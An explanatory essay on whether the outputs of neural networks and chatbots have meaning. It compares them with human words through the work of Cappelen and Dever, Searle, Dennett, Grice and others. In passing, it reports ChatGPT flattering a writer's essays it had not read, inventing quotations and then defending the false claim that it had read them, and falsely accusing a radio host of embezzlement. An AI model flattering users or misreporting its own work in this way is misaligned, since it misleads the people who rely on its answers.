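# Do the outputs of neural networks mean anything? A comparison with human words

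## The question, and why human brains raise a hope of answering it

Artificial neural networks are computer systems, loosely inspired by the brain, that learn their abilities from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People act on their outputs, such as a chatbot's sentence, a label on a photograph, or a score on a loan application. Philosophers of language disagree about whether such outputs mean anything and, if they do, how they come to have meaning. An output with meaning, or content, describes something, so it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Much of the debate compares these networks with people. Hardly anyone doubts that human speech has content, and it too is produced by a neural network, the brain.

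In *Making AI Intelligible*, first published in 2021, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) introduce the problem through a bank customer named Lucie. The bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has output "550". Lucie wants to know what the number means and what makes it mean that. The bank can presumably answer the first question by saying that 550 is a poor credit score and that people with poor scores often fail to repay. The second question is much harder. SmartCredit consists of a great many numbers that a computer multiplies and adds up, and the three digits it produces could just as well be a house number or the price of a sofa. If they are Lucie's credit score, something has to make them mean that.

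Lucie has a practical interest in the answer. If "550" has no content, it cannot be wrong about her, and she can contest only the bank's use of it. The question also matters for chatbots. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT produced lavish praise for a piece it had not retrieved and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that anyone who calls those replies false already treats them as having content. This is a good reason to take the question seriously, but it doesn't settle it, because a sceptic can rephrase the complaint to cover only the false beliefs that readers form from the text.

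### What it is to be about something

Cappelen and Dever illustrate aboutness by contrasting a sock with a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. A detective might infer from a sock that its owner has large feet, but the sock is not about anything and cannot be true or false. The sentence is also a physical thing, made of ink or sound, but it is about a particular tower in Paris, and it is false if it misdescribes that tower. Philosophers use the term "reference" for the relation between the words "the Eiffel Tower" and the tower.

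The puzzle is how ink marks can have meaning when wool does not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, stress that sounds and characters have no significance on their own. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they add that any set of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations. The shape of "550", for example, does not determine which interpretation applies.

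The usefulness of an output doesn't settle whether it means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the outputs of language models have no meaning at all, but they grant that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. These views are consistent, since the detective also gains knowledge from the sock. So even if SmartCredit's scores help a bank avoid bad loans, it remains open whether the scores are about anyone.

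### Three questions that people run together

Suppose a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the capital of Spain, and it replies "Madrid is the capital of Spain". One question is whether those words mean what they ordinarily mean in English. This is a question about expression meaning, the meaning that words have in a language regardless of who produces them. A second question, about speaker meaning, is whether Claude means anything by the words. Stone and Stojnić set that question aside as harder and perhaps more interesting, and argue only about expression meaning. A third question, about internal representation, is whether anything inside Claude stands for Madrid or Spain while it computes the reply.

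People can produce meaningful words without intending their meaning, as when a singer performs an aria she has learned by ear in a language she does not speak. Internal representation can also occur without words. A frog's brain may well contain a state that represents flies, although frogs make no statements.

The question about internal representation also needs its own kind of evidence. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two conditions that most scientifically minded theories of representation have come to share. The inner state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information. For example, a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". Researchers can check whether the model's inner activity carries the information that the subject is plural. In experiments of this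 sort, the model starts to get the verb wrong when they erase that information.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues. They trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found a record of the board inside it, and changed the model's behaviour by altering that record. The same paper warns that decoding information from a system does not show that the system uses it. Millière and Buckner would also ask for a theory of what an inner state is supposed to track, because a real representation can be wrong, and such a theory is needed to say when it is.

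Researchers disagree about how independent the three questions are. Stone and Stojnić think a chatbot's words can have meaning even if the chatbot has no mind and means nothing by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think words have meaning on a given occasion only through the intentions of whoever produces them, so a system that means nothing produces nothing meaningful. Lucie's worry is about the output, and she can have it without supposing that SmartCredit was trying to tell anybody anything.

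### Having a meaning, and what explains it

Lucie's two questions match a standard distinction in philosophy. If "550" means that Lucie is a poor credit risk, that is a semantic fact, a fact about what something means. Whatever makes "550" mean this, and not the price of a sofa, is a metasemantic fact, and metasemantics is the study of such facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) explains the difference with an anthropologist who studies table manners. She might describe which acts at table a community counts as polite and which as rude. Or she might ask what it is about any group of people that gives them one set of manners rather than another. She could answer the first question very well and still have no idea how to answer the second. David Lewis similarly distinguished describing the possible languages from describing the psychological and social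 facts that make one of them the language of a given population. He warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics".

People know semantic facts without knowing the metasemantic facts that explain them. A child in Madrid knows what "Madrid" refers to but has no theory of how names come to refer, and philosophers have many theories but do not agree on one. So the lack of an accepted explanation of how a network's output "550" could get its meaning is only weak evidence that it has none.

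Metasemantic theories disagree about whether meaning depends on anything outside the speaker. Externalists hold that it depends partly on outside things, such as the history of a word, the surroundings and the community. For example, two women in different villages might each have a neighbour called Anna. Even if the women's brains were exactly alike, down to their mental picture of the neighbour, each woman's "Anna" would refer to her own neighbour because they live in different villages. Internalists hold that what goes on inside the system fixes meaning, for instance how each of its words or concepts relates to the others.

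The two camps do not divide neatly into one that grants meaning to machines and one that denies it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* claims that the "stochastic parrot" argument, the charge by Emily Bender and her colleagues that language models string words together without meaning, works only on an externalist view. If so, a defender of machine meaning could avoid it by adopting internalism. But Millière and Buckner report that externalists gave the first major reply to sceptics like Bender, holding that a model's words can refer through their history, as a person's words do. Externalism does not commit anyone to an answer about "550", but it changes which facts count as evidence, since SmartCredit's past and its users become as relevant as its wiring.

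### How a classifier puts out a label

A classifier is a network that sorts its inputs into a fixed list of categories. A typical example, also used in Knet's software tutorial *Softmax Classification*, is a network that identifies handwritten digits from 0 to 9. It receives each image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network's units, or "neurons", are arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer.

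The last layer has ten units, one for each digit, so it yields ten scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Here z_i is the score for category i, p_i is its probability and n is the number of categories. With three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then prints the label with the largest probability. A network that outputs a score such as "550" works in much the same way, except that its last layer produces a single number on a scale.

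The weights start as random numbers, so the network's first labels are about as accurate as random guesses. Engineers then run the network on many images whose digits they already know. Each time, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to raise the probability the network gives the correct digit. After enough rounds, the network also labels most new images correctly.

The network computes ten numbers in a certain order, and the engineers print the labels "0" to "9" beside them. If they had printed the names of ten flowers instead, the network's calculations would have been the same. So the arithmetic of a single run does not connect the fourth number to threes any more than to tulips. The obvious candidate for that connection is the training, in which the fourth position was paired with pictures of threes. Training might likewise connect the "550" in Lucie's problem to creditworthiness.

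### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, does something similar when it predicts the next bit of text, but with a far longer list of categories. Software first splits the preceding text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. Then, layer by layer, a mechanism called attention blends in information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter more in the context. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example Millière and Buckner use. By the upper layers, the vectors depend heavily on the sentence around them.

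The network uses the result to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get nearly all of the probability. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the reply is complete.

The program usually picks a token partly by chance, because always taking the most probable one tends to produce dull and repetitive text. In a common method called nucleus sampling, the program keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to cover, for example, 90 per cent of the probability, and draws one of them at random. According to Mueller's course slides, *Large Language Models* (2026), this method produces more interesting and coherent text than the alternatives. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different sentences.

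Training has two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network goes through a body of text and code, often trillions of words long, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce these penalties. The resulting network is very good at continuing text but not much use in conversation, since a likely continuation of a question may be another question.

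Post-training turns the network into a chatbot. Developers train it further on sample exchanges that show what a helpful reply looks like. They then use human rankings of replies to make the kinds people prefer more probable. Stone and Stojnić note that current products also add standing instructions, retrieved documents, and step-by-step reasoning that the model writes out before its answer.

This description doesn't mention meanings, but it doesn't follow that there are none. Millière and Buckner call a similar mistake the redescription fallacy: because engineers trained a system to predict tokens, people conclude that predicting tokens is all it does. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make the same complaint using the example of a hundred-dollar bill, which is worth a hundred dollars even though a complete list of its dyed linen and cotton fibres would not mention its value.

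### The hope, and why it is guarded

The reply that Cappelen and Dever gave in their earlier book is to turn from the opened network to an opened skull. Suppose a surgeon could look into Lucie's head while she says that she wants a mortgage. The surgeon would see tissue and, with better instruments, cells that set one another off by electrical and chemical signals. None of it would show that her words concern a mortgage, let alone why they do. One can set out the argument like this:

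1. Inspecting a brain does not explain what a person's words mean or what makes them mean it.
2. The words have meaning all the same, so something explains it.
3. Inspecting a network does not explain what its outputs mean either, but after the human case this is no reason to think that they mean nothing.
4. Whatever explains the meaning of human words may also, in some form, explain the meaning of a network's outputs.

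*Going Whole Hog* further supports the claims about inspection. Researchers sometimes look for the input that makes one unit in an image network most active, find that it resembles a dog's snout, and conclude that the unit detects snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the picture is only a distribution of pixels until somebody, in this case the researchers, takes it to be of a snout. They compare this to discovering that neurons in the shape of Argentina light up whenever you think about Aristotle, which would be bizarre but would not show that you were thinking about Argentina.

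The argument seems right on the narrow point that examining the inside of a brain or a network does not by itself explain meaning. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks might feel that this undervalues their work. Erasing the information about plural subjects and finding that the network then gets its verbs wrong is better evidence than a suggestive picture. But Millière and Buckner, who have much more confidence in such methods, also hold that experiments alone cannot establish when an inner state would be incorrect. That requires a theory of what gives the state its content.

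Cappelen and Dever describe people as neural networks, but they use the human case only to prove that a system of simple connected parts can have outputs with content, even though none of the parts means anything alone. The argument would still hold if brains and language models processed words in completely different ways.

The comparison with skulls removes an objection to meaning in networks, but it doesn't supply a reason to believe in it. Cutting open a sock reveals no meaning either, and nobody concludes that socks might be about something. The first reason to believe that networks' outputs have meaning comes from appearances. Mahant observes in a review of *Making AI Intelligible* that the book builds on the premise that the outputs of these systems seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human words. Only a theory of what gives human words their meaning can settle whether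 they do. If the explanation lies in something that people have and networks lack, the hope fails, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye believe that intentions are such a thing. If it lies in a word's history or in a community's practice, as externalists tend to think, the prospects are better, because networks have histories and communities of users too.

Cappelen and Dever call their hope guarded because philosophers developed their theories of meaning for human speakers, and the theories may include conditions that every human speaker meets but that aren't essential to meaning. Philosophers have to separate those conditions from the essential ones before they can apply the theories to SmartCredit. The book lists differences between people and networks that could be obstacles.

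The two authors have since made much bolder claims. *Going Whole Hog* argues that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and the ability to understand questions. Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots produce meaningful sentences but consider the rebuilding unnecessary, because they think a proper theory of human language already covers chatbots. One possible source of meaning for "550" requires no comparison with brains. People built SmartCredit to produce credit scores, and the bank reads its outputs that way.

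## Meaning lent by designers and users

If the bank's reading of SmartCredit explains what "550" means, the score resembles a shopping list. The word "milk" on the list is about milk because the person who wrote it was thinking of milk and wanted somebody to buy some. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something, whether or not anyone intends anything. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a widespread opinion that only mental states have original intentionality, meaning that they are about things in their own right. On this view, sentences, maps and machines have derived intentionality, because they are about things only insofar as creatures with minds make and use them.

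In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that the intentionality computers appear to have exists only in the minds of the people who program them, supply the input and interpret the output. A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals" has shuffled symbols according to their shapes. Searle argued that a person who knows no Chinese could do the same with Chinese characters by following a rule book, giving excellent answers without understanding any of them. He thought we say an automatic door "knows" when to open only because we built it for our purposes and extend our own intentionality to our tools.

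Haugeland had earlier set out the idea of borrowed meaning on his own, though he had doubts about it. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) compares a computer's symbols to smoke signals and writing. On this view, a computer means no more by its symbols than a book means by its sentences.

### Where borrowed meaning works well

The idea that designers and users give outputs their meaning is convincing for simple devices. When someone enters "58 + 67" into a calculator, the "125" it displays is about numbers because people designed the calculator to show sums and use it to find them. At a railway station, software fills in a sign with the current delays. The sign can be about tonight's train without anyone thinking about that train, because somebody at the railway decided in advance what the sign would mean for any number of minutes.

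A bank's form letter is slightly harder to explain. It addresses the customer as "you", but its designers have never met her, so it is unclear how they could have meant her. Stone and Stojnić point out that the same puzzle arises without computers, since a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you" addresses motorists who are strangers to whoever put it up. The letter's designers can intend a rule, such as that "you" refers to whoever receives the letter, without having a particular person in mind.

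People cannot give a machine's outputs any meaning they like. Haugeland imagines finding a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷". These are gibberish if the symbols have their usual meanings, but there are more than a trillion ways to redistribute those meanings among the machine's fifteen symbols. In one of them, "=" means one, "5" means plus, "1" means equals and "÷" means two, so the string reads "1 + 1 = 2". The machine's other strings also become true equations under this reading. Haugeland thinks that such a reading captures a real relation between the machine and arithmetic, since anyone who adopts it can learn about numbers from the machine's outputs and predict those outputs from what they know about numbers. Likewise, the bank can use SmartCredit's outputs as credit scores only if they correlate with people's records of repayment. Nobody could use them as temperatures in Oslo,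 even if the bank announced that they were.

### Alfred's attempts to do without meaning

Cappelen and Dever examine lent meaning through an imaginary conversation between a philosopher and Alfred, an engineer who builds AI systems and thinks philosophy is useless to his work. Alfred begins by claiming that programs don't literally say anything. He says the number 550 means nothing, and the bank should take it into account simply because reliable software produced it.

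The philosopher replies that people make serious decisions because of what they take programs to say. His doctor removed a mole from his back after an app called SkinVision rated it as probably malignant. An American judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because a program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. The philosopher asks whether the operation and the sentence were unjustified if the programs said nothing. This reply is not very strong, because the detective can have good reason to act on the sock even though it says nothing.

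Alfred's better answer is that the doctor was the one speaking. When the doctor said "SkinVision says that your mole is probably malignant", he was loosely telling his patient that the mole was probably malignant. But SkinVision had printed "Malignancy chance = 73%", and it would be quite a coincidence if a meaningless printout matched the doctor's message so well. Alfred explains that the designers added informative labels so that doctors would know what to say. The philosopher replies that the labels can inform the doctor only if they carry some information before he speaks.

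So Alfred says the meaning comes from the programmer. He thinks a programmer whose code prints "Hello World" is greeting the world, and that SkinVision is just a more complicated way for a programmer to speak. The philosopher then asks him to imagine a perverse programmer who leaves the network alone but changes its final message from "Malignancy chance = 73%" to "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If the output means whatever she wants it to mean, SkinVision has become legal software, and very bad legal software, because it judges guilt from photographs of moles. Alfred protests that the training made the network a medical detector and that a silly message can't change that. He is probably right, but this reply abandons his theory, because it makes the training rather than the programmer determine what the output is about.

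The message in the murder example is in English, and English words might seem to keep their meaning whatever the programmer intends. Cappelen and Dever therefore add a case without words. A network called StopSignDetector, meant for self-driving cars, makes a red light blink when the camera picks up a stop sign. Its programmer decides, without changing the code, that the blinking light will mean that there is a giraffe. It would be absurd to conclude that the car now has a very bad giraffe detector.

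These cases refute the claim that one person's private wish fixes what an output means. They are weaker evidence against the claim that meaning comes from everyone who designs, buys and uses a machine. Suppose a hospital installs the perverse version of SkinVision and its doctors notice that the murder message goes with malignant moles. They will soon treat it as a message about moles, and the programmer's joke won't matter. But they can do this only because training made the network respond to malignant moles, so even on this broader view, human purposes only partly explain what the output means.

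Alfred next gives the example of a calculator. He says it is a tool for getting mathematical results, and as long as it works, nobody has to ask what it is "saying". The philosopher suspects that "mathematical results" is a disguised description of content. Alfred answers that we can call a hammer a tool for driving nails without saying anything about what hammers mean. But people use a hammer to get something done, whereas they use a language to learn things. The philosopher groups SkinVision and COMPAS with language, because the doctor and the judge consult them for information and then act themselves.

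This leads Alfred to his most radical position, that outputs are causal prods. He wants a pedestrian detector's beep to make the driver swerve, and he doesn't care whether the beep means there is a pedestrian, or even whether the driver believes there is one. In a fully self-driving car, no one will need to hear the beep.

The philosopher points out that Alfred also wants the car to take him to the right place, so he has to tell it where to go. What he tells it has content, so the car's input still has meaning. Alfred imagines a later car that checks his calendar and works out where he should be. When the philosopher objects that this again describes the car in terms of content, Alfred says he only means that the car will take its passenger where he ought to be.

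The philosopher finally grants that one could describe all of this without mentioning meaning, but replies that one could also describe people that way, as obstacles to steer around, and that we would lose something if we did. If talk of content is no easier to give up for machines than for people, it is worth working out how it might be true of machines. Alfred agrees to hear more, though Cappelen and Dever say they have not refuted him.

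The comparison with people helps only if content explains something about the machine. Cappelen and Dever concede that content explains little about a calculator, because we can learn all we want to know from its circuits. They think modern AI systems are different, because they behave in complicated ways that we cannot understand by inspecting their small parts.

### No designer chose the chatbot's sentence

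Alfred's examples all have a short list of possible outputs, which a programmer can label one by one. Some older programs wrote whole sentences and still fitted the idea of borrowed meaning. A weather report generator, for instance, turns the results of a weather simulation into a written forecast. Stone and Stojnić describe how engineers build such a program as a series of steps that select information and put it into grammatical English. If the data show rain in the north by evening, the program has rules for expressing that in words. The engineers never see tonight's forecast, but they decided which data would lead to which statements. Some philosophers therefore treat these programs as proxies that speak for the teams that built them.

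A chatbot generally has no set of data that it must put into words, and its engineers did not write rules that pair each form of words with what it conveys. Automatic optimisation set the numbers that produce its sentences. When ChatGPT praised Guinzburg's essay with the words "it's a stunning piece", no designer had decided to mention the essay or to refer to it as "it". Stone and Stojnić conclude that designers' intentions cannot give a chatbot's text its meaning in the straightforward way that they give a forecast its meaning.

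Some cases fall in between. If a shop instructs its chatbot to tell customers that refunds take ten days, the shop has chosen the message, though not the wording, and the reply is much like a form letter. A chatbot that retrieves documents is also a little closer to the weather program, since it has some material to report. But people mostly ask chatbots questions that nobody at the company foresaw.

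The company presumably intends its chatbot to write English that people will read as English. This general intention might explain why "stunning" has its usual meaning in ChatGPT's reply. It doesn't easily explain why "it" refers to Guinzburg's essay, which the designers had never heard of. They could perhaps intend a rule, as with "you" in the form letter, that "it" refers to whatever the conversation makes most natural. But then the conventions of English conversation would determine the reference almost entirely, and the company would only be endorsing those conventions.

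Another option is to let the user lend the meaning, but users can misread a chatbot's sentence, so it can't just mean whatever its reader takes it to mean. Otherwise, a user who confused "biannual" with "biennial" would be right about what the sentence meant because she had confused them. There must be some standard, independent of her interpretation, for whether she read it correctly.

### Dennett's vending machine and his robot

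The idea of borrowed meaning assumes that people have meaning of their own to lend. Daniel Dennett denied that they do. He and Haugeland described the belief that no artefact could have our kind of intentionality as a persuasive theme but not really an argument.

Dennett and Haugeland use the example of a coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which they call a two-bitser, "two bits" being slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a certain physical state and accepts the coin. It enters the same state for some worthless metal discs, or slugs. We call accepting a slug a mistake, but the physics is the same in both cases, and one could equally describe the device as a flawless detector of quarters and slugs. It counts as a quarter detector that sometimes errs only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

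Now suppose somebody ships the device to Panama and uses it there. Panama's quarter-balboa coins minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters, so the device accepts them. Nothing inside it has changed, but its owners now want quarter-balboas, and an American quarter counts as a slug.

Most philosophers are happy to say all this about a vending machine. Many of them insist that people are different, and that there is always a fact about what a person's thought means, regardless of anyone's purposes or interpretations. Dennett challenged them with a story about a robot. In the story, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after you, so you build a giant robot to carry your capsule. It has to find energy, avoid danger, and compete or ally with other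 people's robots. Since you will be asleep, it must also make its own plans, some of which may turn out to be against your interests.

On the usual view, the robot has only derived intentionality, however clever it becomes, because you built it to serve your purposes. Dennett replied that people are in the same position. He borrowed Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines, which natural selection has shaped to preserve their genes. If all of the robot's meaning is derived because it serves its builder's purposes, then ours is derived too, from natural selection. Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, so on Dennett's account meaning ultimately comes from a mindless process.

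He accepted two consequences that many people dislike. One is that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, because that depends partly on a history we can't introspect. The other is that where it is unclear what a mental state is for, there may be no further fact about what it means.

Searle's paper predates Dennett's argument but suggests a reply to it. Searle allowed that an artefact could have original intentionality. He thought a man-made machine could think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and he left open whether some other chemistry would do. He denied only that running a program could be enough by itself. He can therefore reject the assumption that whatever is built for a purpose has only borrowed meaning, and Dennett's step from the robot to people fails without that assumption.

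Searle's view also suggests that Dennett treats two kinds of derivation as one. A shopping list gets its content from the shopper's thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts from which ours could get their content. It explains how we came to have brains that produce thoughts, just as it explains how we came to have stomachs that digest food, and we don't describe digestion as borrowed from evolution. Searle himself compared intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, as a biological product of particular causes.

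This is a good answer to the charge that human meaning is borrowed. But the claim that brains have the power to produce intentionality doesn't explain why a given brain state is about quarters, and not about quarters and slugs alike. Dennett's vending machine was most useful to him in raising this question. He at least had a candidate answer, which is that the state's content depends on what it was selected to do.

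Neither Dennett nor Searle thinks that a thing lacks meaning of its own merely because people made it. SmartCredit's outputs could borrow meaning from the people who built it, but the fact that people built it doesn't rule out other sources of meaning.

Haugeland also doubted that being an artefact settles the question. A book takes no notice of what is written in it, which is one reason we credit the statements to its author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and revise them in light of contrary evidence, so it would be hard to deny that the opinions were its own. Chatbots fall somewhere in between. ChatGPT defended and retracted its statements when Guinzburg pressed it, but one claim it defended was that it had read essays it had never opened.

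### Two courts consider the reader

Judges have had to deal with chatbots' words without a theory of what gives those words meaning. In rulings issued in May 2025, two American courts gave weight to the people who read the output.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech. Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court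 made no final ruling on the question.

The legal question of whether an output is speech differs from the philosophical question of whether it means anything. American law can treat flag burning as speech, although it involves no sentence, and leaves some meaningful threats unprotected. A final ruling that the chatbots' output was not speech would not have implied that it was meaningless. Garcia's own complaint depended on what the messages had conveyed to her son.

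*Walters v. OpenAI* came closer to the question of meaning. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the organisation's money. The suit had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI. One of her reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output to state actual facts about Walters. ChatGPT and OpenAI had both warned that the chatbot could be unreliable, and Riehl had material about the real lawsuit and soon established that the accusation was untrue. She also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damages.

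The judge's test concerns how a reasonable person would take a text in the circumstances, so individual readers do not decide what it means. The test also separates understanding a statement from believing it. Riehl could check and reject the accusation only because he understood the words as accusing Walters of embezzlement. Yet nobody at OpenAI had meant to accuse Walters of anything. If words have meaning only through the intentions of whoever produces them, and ChatGPT has no such intentions, then Riehl had no accusation to reject.

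## Whether meaning needs a speaker with intentions

The view that the meaning of words depends on their producer's intentions goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two ways in which things mean something. If a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles. But three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. The detective's sock means large feet only in the way that spots mean measles. Words are more like the bell, because they can mean something false. Grice wanted to explain how anything comes to have that kind of meaning.

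### What Anne means about the keys

Grice started with what a person means on a particular occasion. Suppose Anne tells her flatmate "I know where the keys are", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*. On Grice's account, Anne means this because she has three connected intentions. She intends her flatmate to believe that she knows. She intends him to recognise this intention. And she intends this recognition to be part of his reason for believing it, since she would hardly try to convince him if it were false.

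Grice needed all three because of cases like these. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to believe that its owner did it. But he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because his intention has to stay hidden. Acting openly isn't enough either, because a husband who is shown a photograph of his wife with a lover will draw his own conclusion whatever you intend. If you draw him the same scene, he has no reason to believe it unless he realises that you are trying to tell him something. Grice thought that only the drawing means something.

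Grice suggested, as a first attempt, that the meaning of an expression in a language depends on what people in general intend to get across with it. This leaves some room for meaning that nobody in particular intends. Grice was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red means that the traffic must stop, although it would be odd to say that the local council meant this by the change. He thought that the light's meaning must still somehow involve somebody's intentions. A chatbot's sentence could likewise mean something that nobody in particular intended, while still involving somebody's intentions.

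Later philosophers tied words more closely to the person who produces them. In *Words*, Kaplan (1990) argued that intention determines even which word someone has spoken. He imagines an experimenter who says a name, such as "Rudolf", and asks a volunteer to repeat it. A volunteer with a squeaky voice or a hearing defect has still repeated the name, even if his "Rudolf" sounds nothing like the original. A mischievous volunteer who instead recites names from his own list hasn't repeated anything, although one of them may happen to sound exactly right.

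Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer added that intending to use a word for a particular thing is itself a communicative intention of Grice's kind. Stone and Stojnić point out that, on this view, the writer's intention determines whether "racket" in "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" is the word for a noise or the word for sports equipment, so a system with no intentions has written neither.

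### Sita, the bat and the red glasses

Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw on this tradition to argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with stories about a speaker called Sita. In one, she says "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. She thinks she has seen the mammal, but everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was still false. If that is right, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had every reason to understand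 it differently.

Pronouns raise a similar problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" most naturally refers to Maya. But if Sita is so short-sighted that she needs her red glasses to see anything far away, "she" can easily be read as referring to Sita. Maya might even be wearing Sita's glasses, in which case "she" refers to Maya and "her" to Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can decide between these readings, so if a language model produced the sentences, there would be no fact about which reading was correct.

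What many other words convey also depends on the occasion. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true when the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false when she is comparing him with people in general. In *Heavy Hands, Magic, and Scene-Reading Traps*, Neale (2007) gives the example "The next mayor will have a tough time". A speaker can use it to make a claim about the next mayor of New York, although no rule of English specifies the city.

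Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "tall" is indeterminate in a model's output, with a small exception for outputs that rely on the user's prompt for the word's meaning. If a father asks whether his son is tall for a five-year-old and the chatbot replies "He is quite tall", the father's question presumably makes other five-year-olds the comparison. Much of what chatbots write answers somebody's question, so this exception could cover many outputs. It also suggests that the intention that fixes a word's meaning need not belong to whoever produced the word.

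### From some words to all words

The examples don't yet show that the outputs are meaningless. If nothing settles whether "bat" refers to a mammal or to sports equipment, the sentence still means that one or the other is stuck in the window. And "Madrid is the capital of Spain" contains no obvious ambiguity for an intention to resolve.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore offer a more general argument. Words have their standing meanings by convention, and something must determine which set of conventions applies to a string of letters. Suppose Sita says "There is something in the boot". In Canadian English a boot is a piece of footwear, but in British English it can also be the luggage space of a car. They think that Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. By the same argument, even a sentence that is unambiguous in English needs an intention to make it English.

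If speakers' intentions determine what their words mean, speakers might seem able to mean anything they like. Michaelson's *This and That* (2013) illustrates this worry with Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who insists that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker can't intend to communicate something if she has no reason to think her audience could recognise it. For example, Sita can't use "boot" to mean the trunk of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto if she has no reason to think they could understand her.

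The general argument is right that something must connect a string to English, but the producer's intention is not the only candidate. ChatGPT writes "boot" because developers trained it on text by people who were following the conventions of English, and it usually does so in reply to someone who is following them too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a connection of this sort when they say that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the copy preserves what Carson wrote, although the photocopier intends nothing. They deny that a language model preserves meanings in this way, but they need to explain why only exact copying can provide such a connection.

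### Intentions that nobody has to think about

Ordinary talk may not seem to involve so many intentions, since children speak well before they have the concept of a convention. But Grice had already granted that people rarely make explicit plans to communicate, and that we normally presume they intend what their words usually convey. We also use context to tell which meaning they intend, so nobody brings a bicycle pump to a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire.

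Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the mammal and another for the equipment, and her knowledge of English consists partly of connections between such concepts and words. If a belief containing her mammal concept causes her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she implicitly intends to talk about the mammal. She doesn't have to think about her intention or be able to describe it.

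This makes the premise about intentions easier to accept but the premise about language models harder to defend. Anne's intentions concerned her flatmate's beliefs and his reasons for them, but to have an implicit intention, as defined, a model would mainly need an inner state that stands for bats and causes it to produce the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why models lack even this. Software divides text into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, so a token vocabulary for English is likely to include "ee" but not "aa", and many tokens are not units of meaning. Each token gets one vector, so "bat" has the same vector in a text about caves as in a text about cricket. They add that a network with the same design could process amino acids or a fish's brain activity, and that the network has no way of knowing that its vectors stand for words.

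They also argue that because developers train a model from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit intention it has would be to predict the next one. The program then picks a token partly at random. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street. She could put this in many ways, all expressing the same belief. But a model's possible next tokens can lead to quite different statements, so its answers may contradict each other when someone asks the same question twice.

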